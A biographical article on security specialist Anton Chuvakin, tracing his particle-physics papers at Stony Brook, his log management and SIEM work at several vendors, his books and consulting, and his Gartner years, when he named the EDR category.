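# Anton Chuvakin: from particle physics to security analyst and Google Cloud adviser

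## Physics in Moscow and Stony Brook, up to 2001

Anton Chuvakin is a computer security specialist in the Office of the CISO (chief information security officer) at Google Cloud. He trained as a theoretical physicist and moved into security at the start of the 2000s. Practitioners know him for his books on logs and for his nearly eight years as an analyst at the research firm Gartner. While there, he named endpoint detection and response (EDR), a category of tools that record activity on computers so that defenders can find and stop attacks. He also co-hosts the Cloud Security Podcast by Google.

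A log is a record that a computer, application or network device writes of an event. An entry from a server that accepts remote logins might look like this:

`Mar 3 02:14:07 web01 sshd: Failed password for root from 203.0.113.45`

At 2:14 in the morning, somebody at the network address 203.0.113.45 tried to log in to the machine web01 as "root", the account with full control, and got the password wrong. A single log line recording this means little, since administrators mistype passwords too. Three hundred such lines within a minute, followed by an "Accepted password" line, probably mean that an attacker has guessed the password.

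Security information and event management (SIEM) software is used to spot that sequence. It gathers logs from many systems, puts them in a common form and raises alerts on suspicious combinations. The alerts go to a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches for attacks on an organization and responds to them. Companies that sell SIEM software or other security products and services are called vendors. Before buying, a large organization may consult an industry analyst, a researcher at a firm such as Gartner who advises technology buyers and assesses suppliers. Chuvakin has worked for vendors and as an analyst.

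### Education and the evidence for the physics papers

His biographies list a master's degree from Moscow State University and a PhD from the State University of New York at Stony Brook, based on information from him or his employers. Neither the biographies nor his physics papers give the dissertation's title, year or adviser. The adviser was most likely J. Smith, a Stony Brook theorist who co-wrote all five papers discussed here, but this is a guess.

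The physics papers credited to A. Chuvakin, dated October 1999 to February 2001, are almost certainly his. An initial and surname alone would be weak evidence, but the submission record on the preprint server arXiv for *MS-bar parton densities with NNLO heavy flavor matching conditions*, by Chuvakin and Smith (1999), gives the sender's full name as Anton A. Chuvakin. The other papers place him at the C.N. Yang Institute for Theoretical Physics at Stony Brook, the university where he earned his doctorate. The dates also fit his biographies, in which his security career starts after the last paper, with a job at the vendor netForensics. The papers confirm his Stony Brook years independently of his own accounts but provide no evidence about Moscow.

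### When a heavy quark counts as part of the proton

The papers deal with HERA, a collider in Hamburg where two experiments, H1 and ZEUS, recorded collisions of electrons or positrons with protons. The electron emits a photon, which hits one of the proton's partons, which are quarks and the gluons that bind them. A parton density gives the probability of finding a given type of parton with a fraction *x* of the proton's momentum. It depends on a scale μ, roughly the level of detail at which one looks at the proton. Q² is the square of the momentum that the electron transfers, so it is larger in harder collisions.

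Up, down and strange quarks are light, and everyone counts them as partons. Charm and bottom quarks are harder to classify because they are heavier. The papers assume masses of 1.4 GeV for charm and 4.5 GeV for bottom (physicists give masses in units of energy), while the whole proton has a mass of about 0.94 GeV. At low energies, a charm quark appears only when the photon meets a gluon and the two turn into a charm quark and its antiquark. The collision has to supply the mass of the pair, which sets a threshold at Q²(1/*x* − 1) = 4m², where m is the quark's mass. At *x* = 0.5, charm production needs a Q² of 7.84 GeV² and bottom production needs 81 GeV².

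In fixed-order perturbation theory, one calculates everything in this picture order by order in the strength of the strong force, α_s, and keeps the quark's mass throughout. Its weakness is that higher orders bring in powers of the logarithm ln(Q²/m²). For charm, that logarithm grows from 1.6 at Q² = 10 GeV² to 6.2 at 1,000 GeV², where the omitted terms may not be small. The alternative is to treat charm as another massless parton with its own density, and use the equations that govern how densities change with μ to sum the logarithms to all orders. This should work far above threshold, but it fails close to threshold, where the mass matters most.

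Most of the HERA data lay in between. A variable flavor number scheme is meant to cover the whole range by changing how many types of quark, or flavors, count as partons. *MS-bar parton densities with NNLO heavy flavor matching conditions* supplied densities for such a scheme. Below μ = 1.4 GeV the proton has three flavors (up, down and strange). Charm becomes the fourth at 1.4 GeV, and bottom the fifth at 4.5 GeV. The charm papers use μ² = m² + ½Q²(1 − m²/Q²)², so an event with Q² = 10 GeV² has a μ of about 2.3 GeV and falls in the four-flavor regime.

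At μ = 1.4 GeV only the description of the proton changes, not the proton itself, and the old and new descriptions have to agree. The momentum fractions must still add up to one, so a new charm density alters the gluon density as well. In the first two orders of approximation, the charm density starts from zero at this point. In the next order (NNLO, next-to-next-to-leading order), the densities jump, and charm starts out negative for *x* below 0.007. A density can be negative because, beyond the lowest order, it is a calculating device, and only measurable quantities have to be positive. Chuvakin and Smith found that at small *x* the effects of the jump never die away, however large μ becomes.

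### The CSN scheme and its failure near threshold

A variable flavor number scheme can be constructed in more than one way. In *Comparison between variable flavor number schemes for charm quark electroproduction* (1999), Chuvakin, Smith and van Neerven compared a new scheme, which they called CSN, with an older one called BMSN. They first explained the new initials in their next paper together, as Chuvakin, Smith, van Neerven. BMSN stands for Buza, Matiounine, Smith and van Neerven, so Smith and van Neerven were testing the new scheme against their own earlier work.

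BMSN corrects the fixed-order result by a subtraction and an addition:

F(BMSN) = F(exact) − F(asymptotic) + F(density)

F is a structure function, a quantity that determines how often electrons scatter in a given way. F(exact) is the fixed-order result with the quark's mass kept, F(asymptotic) is the form it takes when Q² is far larger than m², and F(density) is the result with charm treated as a massless parton. Near threshold, F(density) and F(asymptotic) cancel, leaving the fixed-order result. At very high Q², F(exact) and F(asymptotic) cancel, leaving the massless result. CSN removes the logarithms from the full, mass-dependent expressions at every Q², so it keeps the charm mass even in the formula for a photon striking a charm quark already inside the proton. The schemes differ only by powers of m²/Q², which shrink as Q² grows.

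For the main structure function, F₂, the choice made hardly any difference. But in CSN, the longitudinal structure function F_L, which describes scattering by longitudinally polarized photons, turned negative at *x* = 0.005 for Q² between about 2 and 7 GeV², which is physically impossible. Chuvakin and colleagues traced this to the lowest-order longitudinal term, which in CSN is the charm density multiplied by 4m²/Q². At threshold scale, Q² = m², that factor equals 4 and the charm density starts out negative. In BMSN the factor is zero, so the problem never arises. They recommended BMSN, which was also simpler, over CSN, which they had introduced in the same paper.

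Another part of the work fared better. A photon can hit a light quark, which then emits a gluon that splits into a charm pair. Physicists have to decide whether to count this as charm production. Earlier work on these schemes, including BMSN, had overlooked the problem, and unless it is treated carefully, terms in the cube of ln(Q²/m²) fail to cancel. Chuvakin and colleagues divided the events by the squared mass of the pair. Above a cut they set at 10 GeV², the pair is "hard", meaning an experiment could detect it, and it counts as charm. Below the cut, it is "soft" and is counted with the light quarks, where its logarithms cancel against those from charm loops that never produce a visible quark. The effect was small, a few percent of the light-quark F₂ at Q² = 1,000 GeV².

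A few months later, Chuvakin, Smith and van Neerven extended the comparison from charm to bottom quarks in *Bottom quark electroproduction in variable flavor number schemes*. CSN and BMSN again gave almost identical predictions. F_L was again negative, but only at much smaller *x* (0.00005), for Q² between roughly 30 and 150 GeV². They suspected that suitably fitted parton densities would fix this, but nobody had made any. The purely massless treatment did worse, giving a negative F₂ at *x* = 0.05 for Q² below about 35 GeV². Fixed-order theory gave nearly the same results as both variable schemes, and they concluded that the analysis of HERA's bottom data did not require a variable scheme.

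### Comparison with data, and a program

Charm allowed a direct test, because the measurements existed. Chuvakin, Smith and Harris (2000), in *Variable flavor number schemes versus fixed order perturbation theory for charm quark electroproduction*, used H1 and ZEUS counts of D* mesons, particles that contain a charm quark. They assumed that 23.5 percent of charm quarks end up in one, and corrected the predictions for the events that the detectors miss. For two ZEUS data sets the total cross sections, a measure of how often the process occurs, came out as follows, in nanobarns:

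| Range of Q² (GeV²) | ZEUS measurement | Fixed order | BMSN | CSN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1,350 | 2.33 | 2.86 | 2.51 | 2.48 |
| 1 to 600 | 8.31 | 9.29 | 8.43 | 8.55 |

Taken alone, these totals slightly favor the variable schemes. In the upper row, the fixed-order prediction exceeds the measurement by 0.53, while the combined experimental error is a little under 0.2. The paper called that result "slightly higher" and drew no conclusion from it. There was some justification for this, because the normalization depended mainly on the points at the lowest Q², where data were thin, and the usual settings of the fixed-order program would have lowered its prediction there by about ten percent. At large Q², the three calculations differed by only 4 percent.

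Chuvakin and colleagues concluded that they could not distinguish between the approaches using the data, and that physicists did not yet have to abandon fixed-order theory. To see clear differences, physicists would need data at *x* above about 0.2 and Q² above 100 GeV², or better data at Q² between 2 and 20 GeV². Together with the bottom-quark result, this meant that the variable schemes were well motivated in theory but hardly needed in practice at HERA.

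The last paper in the series describes software. Chuvakin and Smith (2001), in *Evolution program for parton densities with perturbative heavy flavor boundary conditions*, released ADENS, a program of 11,658 lines in the language C that calculates how parton densities change with μ. In its simplest form the equation it solves is

∂f(y, μ²)/∂ln μ² = (α_s/2π) ∫ (dx/x) P(y/x, μ²) f(x, μ²), with *x* running from y to 1.

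A parton with momentum fraction *x* can radiate and drop to a smaller fraction *y*, with a probability given by the splitting function P. The density at *y* therefore depends on the densities at every larger *x*. ADENS places *x* on a grid and interpolates between the points, which turns the integral into a weighted sum. Deriving the weights analytically avoided a numerical integration and made the program faster than similar codes.

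Accuracy mattered more than usual because the schemes depend on large terms cancelling near threshold. In the charm paper, the terms cancelled to three significant places only because the authors matched the orders of approximation term by term. Small numerical errors in the densities would have ruined the cancellation. Both authors kept a copy of ADENS on Stony Brook's physics server, and they did not record who had written which part.

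### What later physicists made of CSN

Robert Thorne of University College London, who co-authored a competing scheme, still listed "Chuvakin-Smith" among the available prescriptions in his 2011 conference talk *Heavy Quark Treatment*. He credited the three authors with the division into soft and hard pairs. But he called each of the contributions "tiny" and, rather than adopt the division, left them all with the light quarks for the time being.

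Guzzi, Nadolsky and colleagues (2012) presented a rival scheme in *General-mass treatment for deep inelastic scattering at two-loop accuracy*. They cited CSN for its careful definition of heavy-quark production, but they also raised a serious objection to both BMSN and CSN, which was that these schemes recalculate the four-flavor densities from the three-flavor ones at each μ and so never sum the logarithms. The objection seems mistaken for CSN, because in the 1999 charm paper Chuvakin and his co-authors evolved their four-flavor densities above μ = 1.4 GeV and plotted the evolved charm density against the fixed-order one to show the effect of the summation.

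Neither Thorne nor Guzzi and colleagues mention anyone who fitted data with CSN. The ABM group, which produces parton densities for other physicists, did fit data with BMSN, the scheme that Chuvakin and his co-authors had recommended.

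## Log management, books and consulting, 2001 to 2011

By early 2002, about a year after his last physics paper, Chuvakin was working for a security vendor. Chuvakin (2006) wrote on his blog on March 15 that he had just left his employer of "4 years, 1 month and 3 weeks", which means he started there in late January 2002. He didn't name the company, but it was almost certainly netForensics, because he signed an article as its security strategist during those years. He had begun changing fields earlier, and Chuvakin (2011) recalled going to one of his first security conferences "probably in 2001 or so".

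### Three vendors and a consultancy

netForensics sold security information management software, a forerunner of SIEM. Fisher (2004), in *Meshing Security Data*, called the company a pioneer and one of the first vendors to propose pulling together data from devices across a network and looking for patterns in it. Its customers had more firewall and event data than they could read, as Steiniger (2004), in *Increasing Security Effectiveness with netForensics*, explained. Chuvakin's own account is that he helped design the product, researched new security features and worked on plans for later versions. His title varies with the biography. He was "Security Strategist" at the time and "Chief Security Strategist" in O'Reilly's *Anton Chuvakin*, a later author page.

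On March 22, 2006, he announced that he had joined LogLogic as director of product management. LogLogic sold appliances, ready-made machines that collect logs from a company's network. According to CRN's *Log Management Vendor Logs New Channel*, the company was looking for resellers to help customers with regulations that require audit trails. By May 2008 his title was Chief Logging Evangelist, according to a webcast announcement (O'Reilly, 2008). Accounting Today's *Anton Chuvakin* lists product planning, research, work with standards organizations and help for important customers as part of the job.

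Chuvakin's next move, to Qualys, drew so much attention on his blog that Chuvakin (2008) ranked it first among October's topics. *User:Anton Chuvakin*, his profile on the wiki of the software security foundation OWASP, lists his title as Director of PCI Compliance Solutions. PCI DSS is the payment card industry's security standard for organizations that handle card data. Qualys sold vulnerability scanning as an online service, and its PCI product let merchants scan their networks from outside and fill in the yearly self-assessment questionnaire the standard requires.

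Garcia (2009) reported in *Qualys Extension to Its PCI Compliance Set to Help SMBs* that smaller merchants were using the questionnaire to answer for the parts of their networks that Qualys's external scans could not reach. PCI Connect, which Qualys announced that April, was meant to fill the gap with data from other vendors' tools. For example, a wireless scanner could send its results in a common format straight into the questionnaire. Qualys (2009) called it an industry first that would help merchants document and meet all 12 of the standard's requirements. Chuvakin (2009) announced on April 20 that PCI Connect "is OUT!" and that nothing excited him more, but a week later Garcia still expected it around July.

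He stayed at Qualys for less than a year. By September 21, Chuvakin (2009) was ending his posts with a note that he had left and was available for consulting, and within a week he was using the name Security Warrior Consulting. Chuvakin (2011) said his work was defining, building, deploying and marketing security products, mostly SIEM and log management, and helping organizations with PCI DSS strategy. Vendors also paid him to write white papers. When he published one for ObserveIT in May, Chuvakin (2011) said the vendor had paid "but thinking and research are all mine". A day later, commenting on Gartner's annual ranking of SIEM vendors, he mentioned that four of the leaders had been his clients. He disclosed these ties, but they are a reason to read his product advice from this period with some care.

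### From a log line to an alert

Log management means collecting, storing, searching and reviewing logs from many systems in one place, for any purpose. SIEM has a narrower purpose. Chuvakin (2008) pointed out that the S stands for security, while log management is about logs "for all uses inside and outside of security". The two overlap in practice.

Suppose that somebody at the internal address 10.0.8.21 is guessing the password of an employee, jsmith, in the early hours of March 3, 2011. The intruder fails five times on web01, a Linux web server, and four times on files02, a Windows file server, then gets into db03, a database server. Simplified, the last failure on each of the first two machines and the successful login look like this:

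```
Mar 3 02:14:07 web01 sshd: Failed password for jsmith from 10.0.8.21
EventID=4625 Computer=files02 User=jsmith IP=10.0.8.21 Time=2011-03-03T07:15:22Z
2011-03-03 02:16:40 -0500 db03 LOGIN result=OK user=JSMITH src=10.0.8.21
```

The first step in log management is **collection**. Linux machines and most network devices can send entries to a central server through syslog, a long-established logging protocol. Windows keeps its events in a different form, so a company either installs a small program, called an agent, on each Windows machine to forward them or has a central collector fetch them. Chuvakin compared the two methods in February 2008. Agents use up memory and processor time, and somebody has to install and manage them on many machines, which he considered the main reason IT staff hated them. A central collector avoids this, but it may hold the passwords to all the servers, so an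 intruder who breaks into it gets those too. A log management system also keeps the original lines, since an investigator may need them months later.

**Parsing** cuts each line into fields, which requires a separate rule for every format. In the web01 line, the user name follows "for" and the address follows "from". In the files02 line, 4625 is the Windows code for a failed login.

**Normalization** gives the fields the same names, values and units everywhere. The clock on web01 shows New York time, five hours behind universal time (UTC), and db03 writes the user's name in capitals. After normalization the three records can be compared:

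| Time (UTC) | Machine | User | Source address | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:14:07 | web01 | jsmith | 10.0.8.21 | login | failure |
| 07:15:22 | files02 | jsmith | 10.0.8.21 | login | failure |
| 07:16:40 | db03 | jsmith | 10.0.8.21 | login | success |

*Five Mistakes of Security Log Analysis*, which Chuvakin wrote while at netForensics, lists skipping this step as the third mistake. Without it, he wrote, a company needs a different expert for each kind of log, because a good Unix administrator may not understand an obscure Windows record. He also promoted CEE, a proposed common standard for log entries that would have made the translation easier. When the vendor Alert Logic drafted a separate format for cloud systems, he summed it up in February 2011 as "Bad log + cloud ID = really bad cloud log". He liked one idea in the draft, an identifier that would let an analyst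 follow a single request through the logs.

**Correlation** means looking for a pattern across the records. He had written about this step in a May 2004 journal article, *Security Event Analysis through Correlation*. A rule for this case might require at least eight failed logins for one user from one address within five minutes, on any machines, followed by a successful login from that address within the next five minutes. Neither web01 nor files02 recorded eight failures, and db03 recorded only an ordinary login, but the rule matches because the SIEM counts all nine failures together.

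The SIEM then raises an **alert** with the ten records attached, perhaps with a higher priority if db03 holds card numbers. In the last step, **review**, an analyst decides what happened. It could be an attack, or jsmith working late and mixing up his passwords. The analyst finds out whose computer has the address 10.0.8.21, checks what the session on db03 did next and calls jsmith. If it was an attack, the analyst disables the account. If harmless activity keeps triggering the alert, somebody has to adjust the rule.

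A small fault anywhere in the chain can prevent the alert. If nobody collects logs from web01, the SIEM receives only four failures and raises no alert. If the clock on db03 runs ten minutes slow, the successful login seems to come before the failures. An intruder who tries one password an hour never triggers the rule.

### PCI DSS and the market for logs

Many companies built all this because of PCI DSS. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI ASV Compliance Test Agreement* (2008) describes the council, which manages the standard, as an international consortium of payment systems companies. A shop that takes cards has to comply or risk fines and higher processing charges after a theft. Requirement 10, on logging, covers which events to record and what each record must contain, such as the user, the time and whether the action succeeded, much the same fields as in the table above. Companies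 also have to review logs daily, which is impractical by hand on all but the smallest networks.

The standard, however, left much unspecified. When a reader asked exactly what a company must log, Chuvakin answered on February 11, 2008, that no such list existed. An auditor would accept or reject a logging policy but would not write one, so consultants and vendors' engineers interpreted the requirement for each customer. LogLogic's engineers did this for their customers, and Chuvakin, as a consultant, wrote log review procedures for a client and then published them with the client's details removed. The procedures were his blog's second most popular item of 2011, according to *Annual Blog Round-Up* (Chuvakin, 2012).

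Critics complained that PCI DSS was too prescriptive and encouraged companies to tick boxes. Chuvakin (2008) replied on September 22 that if a standard requires a tool ("must use a firewall"), some companies will install a firewall that lets everything through, but if it requires only a result ("must be secure"), some will say they don't know how and do nothing. He preferred requiring the tool, at least for companies with little security experience, and thought that more mature ones might do better with a required result.

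He had many stories about how little experience some of them had. In one, which he took from another blog, a shop owner filling in the self-assessment form called to the store manager to ask if they had a firewall. The manager confused it with a fire extinguisher, thought theirs was up to date, and ticked the box.

Chuvakin became less comfortable with the side effects of PCI DSS. In a post of December 11, Chuvakin (2009) still held that the "PCI push for more logging clearly helped both compliance and security". But he also described a new trade in "fake PCI security", and vendors spending money on features for auditors that might otherwise have gone into stopping attackers. After a panel in Chicago, he reported that the audience feared auditors more than hackers. He had no figures comparing thefts before and after the standard, and he earned part of his living from it. His narrower claim,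 that some companies did security work only because PCI DSS made them, is easier to believe.

### Books, teaching and the Honeynet Project

Chuvakin wrote *Security Warrior* (O'Reilly, January 2004) with Cyrus Peikari. The book is mostly about how attacks work. It starts with reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code, and then covers attacks on networks and operating systems. The last part is about defense, including the analysis of logs and audit trails, intrusion detection and forensics.

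*PCI Compliance* (Syngress) is a practical guide to the PCI standard. Chuvakin was one of several contributors to the first edition in 2007. He wrote the second edition, published in 2009, with Branden Williams, a PCI specialist. New editions followed in 2012 and 2014 as the standard changed.

Chuvakin wrote *Logging and Log Management*, the book closest to his specialty, with Kevin Schmidt and Christopher Phillips. It came out in 2012, after he had joined Gartner, and covers what a log is, syslog, correlation, data mining, reporting and how to plan a complete system. The author note in The Portobello Bookshop's listing still describes him as "developing his security consulting practice", so it probably dates from before August 2011. He also contributed chapters to other books, including *Hacker's Challenge 3*, which teaches incident response through short mystery stories.

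By 2011 he was teaching SEC434, a log management class at the security training organization SANS. SANS Internet Storm Center's *A few preliminary log analysis thoughts* listed him with Tina Bird and Marcus Ranum, both well known, as probably the top people working on log analysis. In January, Chuvakin (2008) quoted a SANS interviewer who introduced him as "probably the number one authority on system logging in the world". Both compliments came from an organization at whose conferences he taught.

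Chuvakin was also a volunteer of sorts for the Honeynet Project, a not-for-profit group that studies attackers, often with decoy systems. He contributed to its book *Know Your Enemy II* (2004) and announced its tools on his blog. By February 2011 he was the project's Chief PR Officer. In September 2010 the project released a contest based on the logs of a compromised server, in which entrants had to work out how the attackers got in and how many had succeeded. Chuvakin (2010) asked readers to invent a new method while solving it.

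### The arguments of the Security Warrior blog

His blog, also called *Security Warrior*, had 4,007 subscribers by the end of July 2011. It was chatty, rude about vendors and full of smileys. In his last week before joining Gartner, he cleared his backlog of posts, several of which give the fullest versions of arguments he had been making for years.

On July 29 he wrote about broken SIEM deployments, in which a company buys a SIEM for real-time monitoring before it has anyone to do the monitoring. Many of the early products, which dated from the 1990s, collected only the logs needed for real-time alerts, so the company has monitoring features it cannot use and collection features too weak for much else. Chuvakin had seen companies neglect such a system, discard it, buy a log management product to put underneath it, or build that layer themselves from syslog and open-source tools. In his experience,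 buying the layer had worked best and building it had worked fairly often. Either way, he thought the company should go from "get some logs – ignore all logs" to collecting all or most of them and reviewing some.

The reasoning is sound, as the missing web01 logs in the example suggest. His evidence is his own impressions, without numbers, and the remedy he rated highest was a product sold by LogLogic, his former employer and client. But on July 25 he also described how to manage logs with no money and one hour a week. His plan was to turn an old Linux computer into a log server, spend a few weeks setting other machines to send their logs to it, install the free alerting tool OSSEC with every alert switched on, and then switch off the useless ones. He thought this "just might work" for organizations short of both time and money.

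In a poll Chuvakin ran in early 2008, the most common complaint was that people collected logs but had no time to look at them. On May 26, 2011, he said an organization would benefit from moving from log management to SIEM only if it was ready to respond soon after an alert, had a SOC or at least one person assigned to regular monitoring, and accepted the work of tuning the product.

Practitioners with nothing to sell said similar things. The security blogger pmelson (2008) wrote that such a tool succeeds when talented people tune and manage it, and "will fail miserably if you are hands-off with it". Chuvakin, who was a consultant, went further on July 31, 2011, and told every SIEM buyer to pay for outside services as well, even buyers with extensive experience. This advice fits poorly with what he had written in May, that companies which started with free or home-made tools, learned by doing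 the work themselves, and bought a commercial SIEM later succeeded more often than those that bought one on the first day.

In the same July 31 post, Chuvakin asked whether SIEM would ever be as simple as a firewall. He answered "No, never", because no engineering could remove the complexity of security monitoring. In the summary of a talk for November 2010, he described buyers who discovered they were unready for correlation, despite vendors' promises that the tools were "easy to use". Alert Logic's answer to the complexity was to have a provider host the whole system. In 2009 it predicted that all but the largest organizations would stop managing logs on their own premises, and Chuvakin called this a "very, very bold statement".

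A provider can take over collection, parsing and much of the rule writing, but it still doesn't know whether jsmith works at two in the morning. Chuvakin made the same point when he wrote that outsiders alone could not run a SIEM. He was right, though "never" is a strong word, and he expected SIEM products to work better out of the box in future. The comparison also understates how much firewalls need competent staff, as his own 2008 example of a firewall that lets everything through shows.

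His July 28 post starts with 10 megabytes to 10 gigabytes of logs from a system where something has gone wrong. Like most people, he would load them into Splunk, a search engine for logs. But to search, an investigator must already know what to look for. A hint such as a suspect's name helps, but leads to what he called "tunnel vision". In the example, a search for jsmith finds the ten logins. Counting the machines that each address contacted might show that 10.0.8.21 had also entered six others under a different name, which no search for jsmith would find. An investigator therefore also needs a tool that summarizes all the logs by source, type and time, to help decide which questions to ask.

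He had been saying this since his netForensics days, when the fifth mistake on his list of five was looking only for what one already knows is bad. The tools still lagged behind this advice. Among open-source products, he thought only OSSIM, a free SIEM, could do the job, and he disliked how it imported old logs. AlienVault, the company behind OSSIM, was one of his clients.

### The last post

In "The Last Blog Post!", dated July 31, 2011, at 11:59 p.m., Chuvakin announced that he would join Gartner the next day as a research director. He described "two VERY successful years" of consulting that had sometimes kept him busier than he wanted. He named Novell, RSA, LogLogic, NitroSecurity, eGestalt, ObserveIT, Tripwire and AlienVault as clients, and disguised others with labels such as "Big Insurance Company".

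Gartner's policy also required him to give up his six advisory board seats, at Dasient, Securonix, nexTier Networks, Savant Protection, eGestalt and Rapid.IO. Securonix (2010) had announced his appointment thirteen months earlier, saying he would advise it on market trends, partnerships and the direction of its technology.

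## Gartner and the naming of EDR, 2011 to 2019

Chuvakin worked in Gartner for Technical Professionals, a research service for the people who choose and run a company's technology. When his team was hiring in March 2014, he described the job as research, writing, guiding clients by phone and speaking at events. Clients booked one-hour calls to ask about their own projects. Analysts also attended vendors' briefings, reviewed colleagues' papers, did a little consulting and joined sales calls for the research service. His colleague Augusto Barros recalled in *From my Gartner Blog* that he had also advised some of the industry's major vendors.

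Chuvakin rose from research director to VP Distinguished Analyst at Gartner. In his farewell post, *The Last Blog Post!* (2019), he estimated his output at "hundreds, possibly thousands" of client calls, many dozens of papers, dozens of conference talks and nearly 500 blog posts. He wrote most of the papers with co-authors such as Barros and, later, Anna Belak. Gartner sold the papers to subscribers, so outsiders know his work there mainly from the blog.

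In some of the early posts, he refined what he had argued as a consultant. He still wanted companies to collect nearly everything, but in September 2012 he added that a SIEM should receive only logs that somebody already knows how to use, and that the rest belong in a cheaper log management system. He thought $50,000 was a great price for an appliance that stores 100,000 log messages a second, but that a SIEM that analyzes that many would probably cost millions. He called this selective approach "output-driven SIEM", a term he had picked up from another specialist and later claimed only to have popularized.

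### Why a category name matters

A company shopping for a security tool needs to know which products to compare and what those products should do. An analyst firm answers both questions when it names a category, defines it and lists examples. A vendor missing from the list may never hear from the buyer, so it has a reason to make its product match the definition.

Vendors also paid to spread Gartner's terms. In 2014 Gartner offered a comparison of network monitoring vendors to 40,000 subscribers, and a little over 4,000 of them viewed it. Vendors bought online reprints, which readers viewed about 18,700 times, according to the Supreme Court of Connecticut's ruling in *NetScout Systems, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc.* (2020), a lawsuit over the comparison.

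Vendors also used Chuvakin's own research in their advertising. CrowdStrike advertised that its Falcon Host product had "all of the capabilities laid out by Gartner" in a June 2016 paper by Barros and Chuvakin. Cisco's *Endpoint Protection Platform EPP vs Endpoint Detection Response EDR* compared a Cisco product with Gartner's definitions and concluded that the product came closest to EDR. These advertisements show that vendors described their products in Gartner's words, but it is harder to know how often they changed the products to fit.

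### Endpoint Threat Detection & Response

Chuvakin named the category "Endpoint Threat Detection & Response", or ETDR, on July 26, 2013, after what he described as a "long agonizing process" of talking to vendors, companies and other analysts. The category covered tools mainly for detecting and investigating suspicious activity on individual computers.

Chuvakin said he chose "endpoint" to distinguish these tools from ones that watch the network. He preferred "threat" because the tools dealt with more than malware and officially declared incidents. "Detection" and "response" were the tools' main uses. He answered the objection that "endpoint" suggests workstations and leaves out servers by saying that this "minor loss of precision" was acceptable for brevity. Other people, he added, would already find four words too long.

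His examples were Mandiant's MIR and MSO, Carbon Black, two EnCase products from Guidance Software, RSA ECAT, CounterTack and CrowdStrike. Tanium, Bit9 and HBGary did other things too, so he applied the name only to their relevant features. He distinguished these tools from traditional computer forensics, in which an investigator copies and examines an entire disk. Some of the tools could do this, but it was not their focus. He thought the newer products for blocking attacks needed a separate category, but they were "not my problem at this point".

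Chuvakin was still using the term ETDR in March 2014. By August 2015 he was writing "EDR, formerly ETDR", and in an update to the naming post that year he said Gartner's research now used the shorter form. He didn't say who had dropped the word "threat" from the name.

### What the recorder kept and antivirus did not

Antivirus software then relied heavily on signatures, patterns that identify malware already found and analyzed. In January 2013 the New York Times reported that intruders had installed 45 pieces of custom malware on its network over three months, and that its Symantec antivirus had caught only one of them (quoted in Schneier, *New York Times Hacked by China*). Symantec replied that customers should not use the signature-based part of its products alone. The count came from Mandiant, which had a commercial interest because it sold one of the tools on Chuvakin's list, but the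 count is plausible because signatures would be expected to miss malware written for a single target.

Carbon Black worked differently. 44CON's *Carbon Black* compared it to a surveillance camera that is always recording. In a demonstration that *Carbon Black* (2011), a post on a Windows forensics blog, recounts, Mike Viscuso started from an infection with FakeRean, a fake antivirus program, and traced it back to a problem with Java in the browser. With invented file names and addresses, the full record of such an infection might look like this:

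| Recorded event | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|
| browser.exe starts java.exe | The infection began with a web page |
| java.exe writes the file av2011.exe | Java put the program on the disk |
| java.exe starts av2011.exe | The user didn't start it |
| av2011.exe changes the Windows registry | It will run again after a restart |
| av2011.exe connects to 198.51.100.7 | Other infected computers may contact this address |

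The version in the demonstration recorded only the programs that ran and the files they wrote. An update was to add recording of registry changes and network connections.

If antivirus software had recognized av2011.exe, it would have removed the file and noted its name. The investigator would still not have known how the file got there, and the same web page could have infected the computer again the next day. If the software had not recognized the file, it would have raised no alert and probably left no useful record. The recorder kept every event before anyone knew which ones mattered, so an investigator could review them weeks later and search other computers for the same file. In this form, though, it did not stop the infection.

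### Did he invent EDR?

EDR tools existed before the term did. *Streamlining Tech Support And Rooting Out 'Evil'* (Needle, 2008) reported that Mandiant launched the first version of MIR in January 2008. Mandiant (2011) advertised "host-based incident response" for version 2.0 and argued that nobody could rely on prevention alone any longer. An incident responder who had tested Carbon Black in 2011 welcomed it in Security Braindump's *Incident Response in 3.08 MB* (2012) because patching and restricted user accounts were keeping out fewer attacks than before.

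Chuvakin, however, claims only the term. "I coined the term!" he wrote in 2019, and SANS's *Dr. Anton Chuvakin* credits him with "inventing the term". That is fair, although his 2013 version was "endpoint threat detection and response", which included the word "threat".

Two months before Chuvakin's post, Dark Reading's *Gathering More Security Data From Your Endpoints* (2013) described the gap these tools filled but had no common name for them. Somebody else would probably have named them if he had not. Forrester, a rival analyst firm, had its own category, "Endpoint Visibility and Control", which its *Say "Small Footprint" Again. I Dare You, I Double Dare You* (2014) applied to tools that record programs, file changes and network activity. Its list of new endpoint products also included Carbon Black, CounterTack, CrowdStrike, Guidance and Tanium. By 2020, Forrester was using "EDR" in *The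 Evolution Of Enterprise Detection And Response*, although the E stood for "enterprise" in its report titles.

Chuvakin defined which products belonged in the category and what they were for. Buyers could now compare a forensics product, an incident response appliance and a "surveillance camera" as competitors. Forrester's name described what such a tool can see and control, while his described the job it was used for, which may have made the purchase easier to justify. Chuvakin (2018) reported in *Our 2018 Update for "Endpoint Detection and Response Architecture and Operations Practices"* that most business cases for EDR were about cheaper incident response, faster and better detection, and a deeper view of endpoints.

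The name EDR also became a model for others. Palo Alto Networks replaced the E with an X to make XDR, for products that add network and cloud data. Names for network, identity and cloud versions followed the same pattern. SquareX's *From EDR to Cloud to AI with Anton Chuvakin*, the notes to a podcast with him as guest, credits him with starting the "DR" convention. In 2025 he wrote that XDR had "fortunately died".

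Chuvakin's distinction between EDR and prevention tools held up less well. Gartner (2014) estimated that in 2013 under 5 percent of endpoint protection products, the successors of antivirus, could monitor user activity and support forensics, and predicted that 80 percent would by 2018. In 2020 Forrester told buyers to expect EDR and prevention in one product. Gartner's *Critical Capabilities for Endpoint Protection Platforms* (2025) lists "EDR Functionality" as one criterion among many.

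### The SOC visibility triad

In the 2018 paper, Chuvakin acknowledged that an intruder who controls a computer may be able to falsify what the EDR tool on it reports. He advised checking such data against other sources, such as network monitoring. His *Your SOC Nuclear Triad*, published on August 4, 2015, had already presented a model based on combining sources.

Chuvakin based his triad for a SOC on the Cold War nuclear triad, which combined bombers, land-based missiles and submarine missiles so that no first strike could destroy them all. His version consisted of SIEM, EDR and network forensics tools, which capture the traffic itself and details such as an email's subject line. It was meant to reduce the chance that an attacker stays on the network long enough to succeed. He compared threat intelligence and malware analysis to a suitcase nuke, meaning that they were useful extras.

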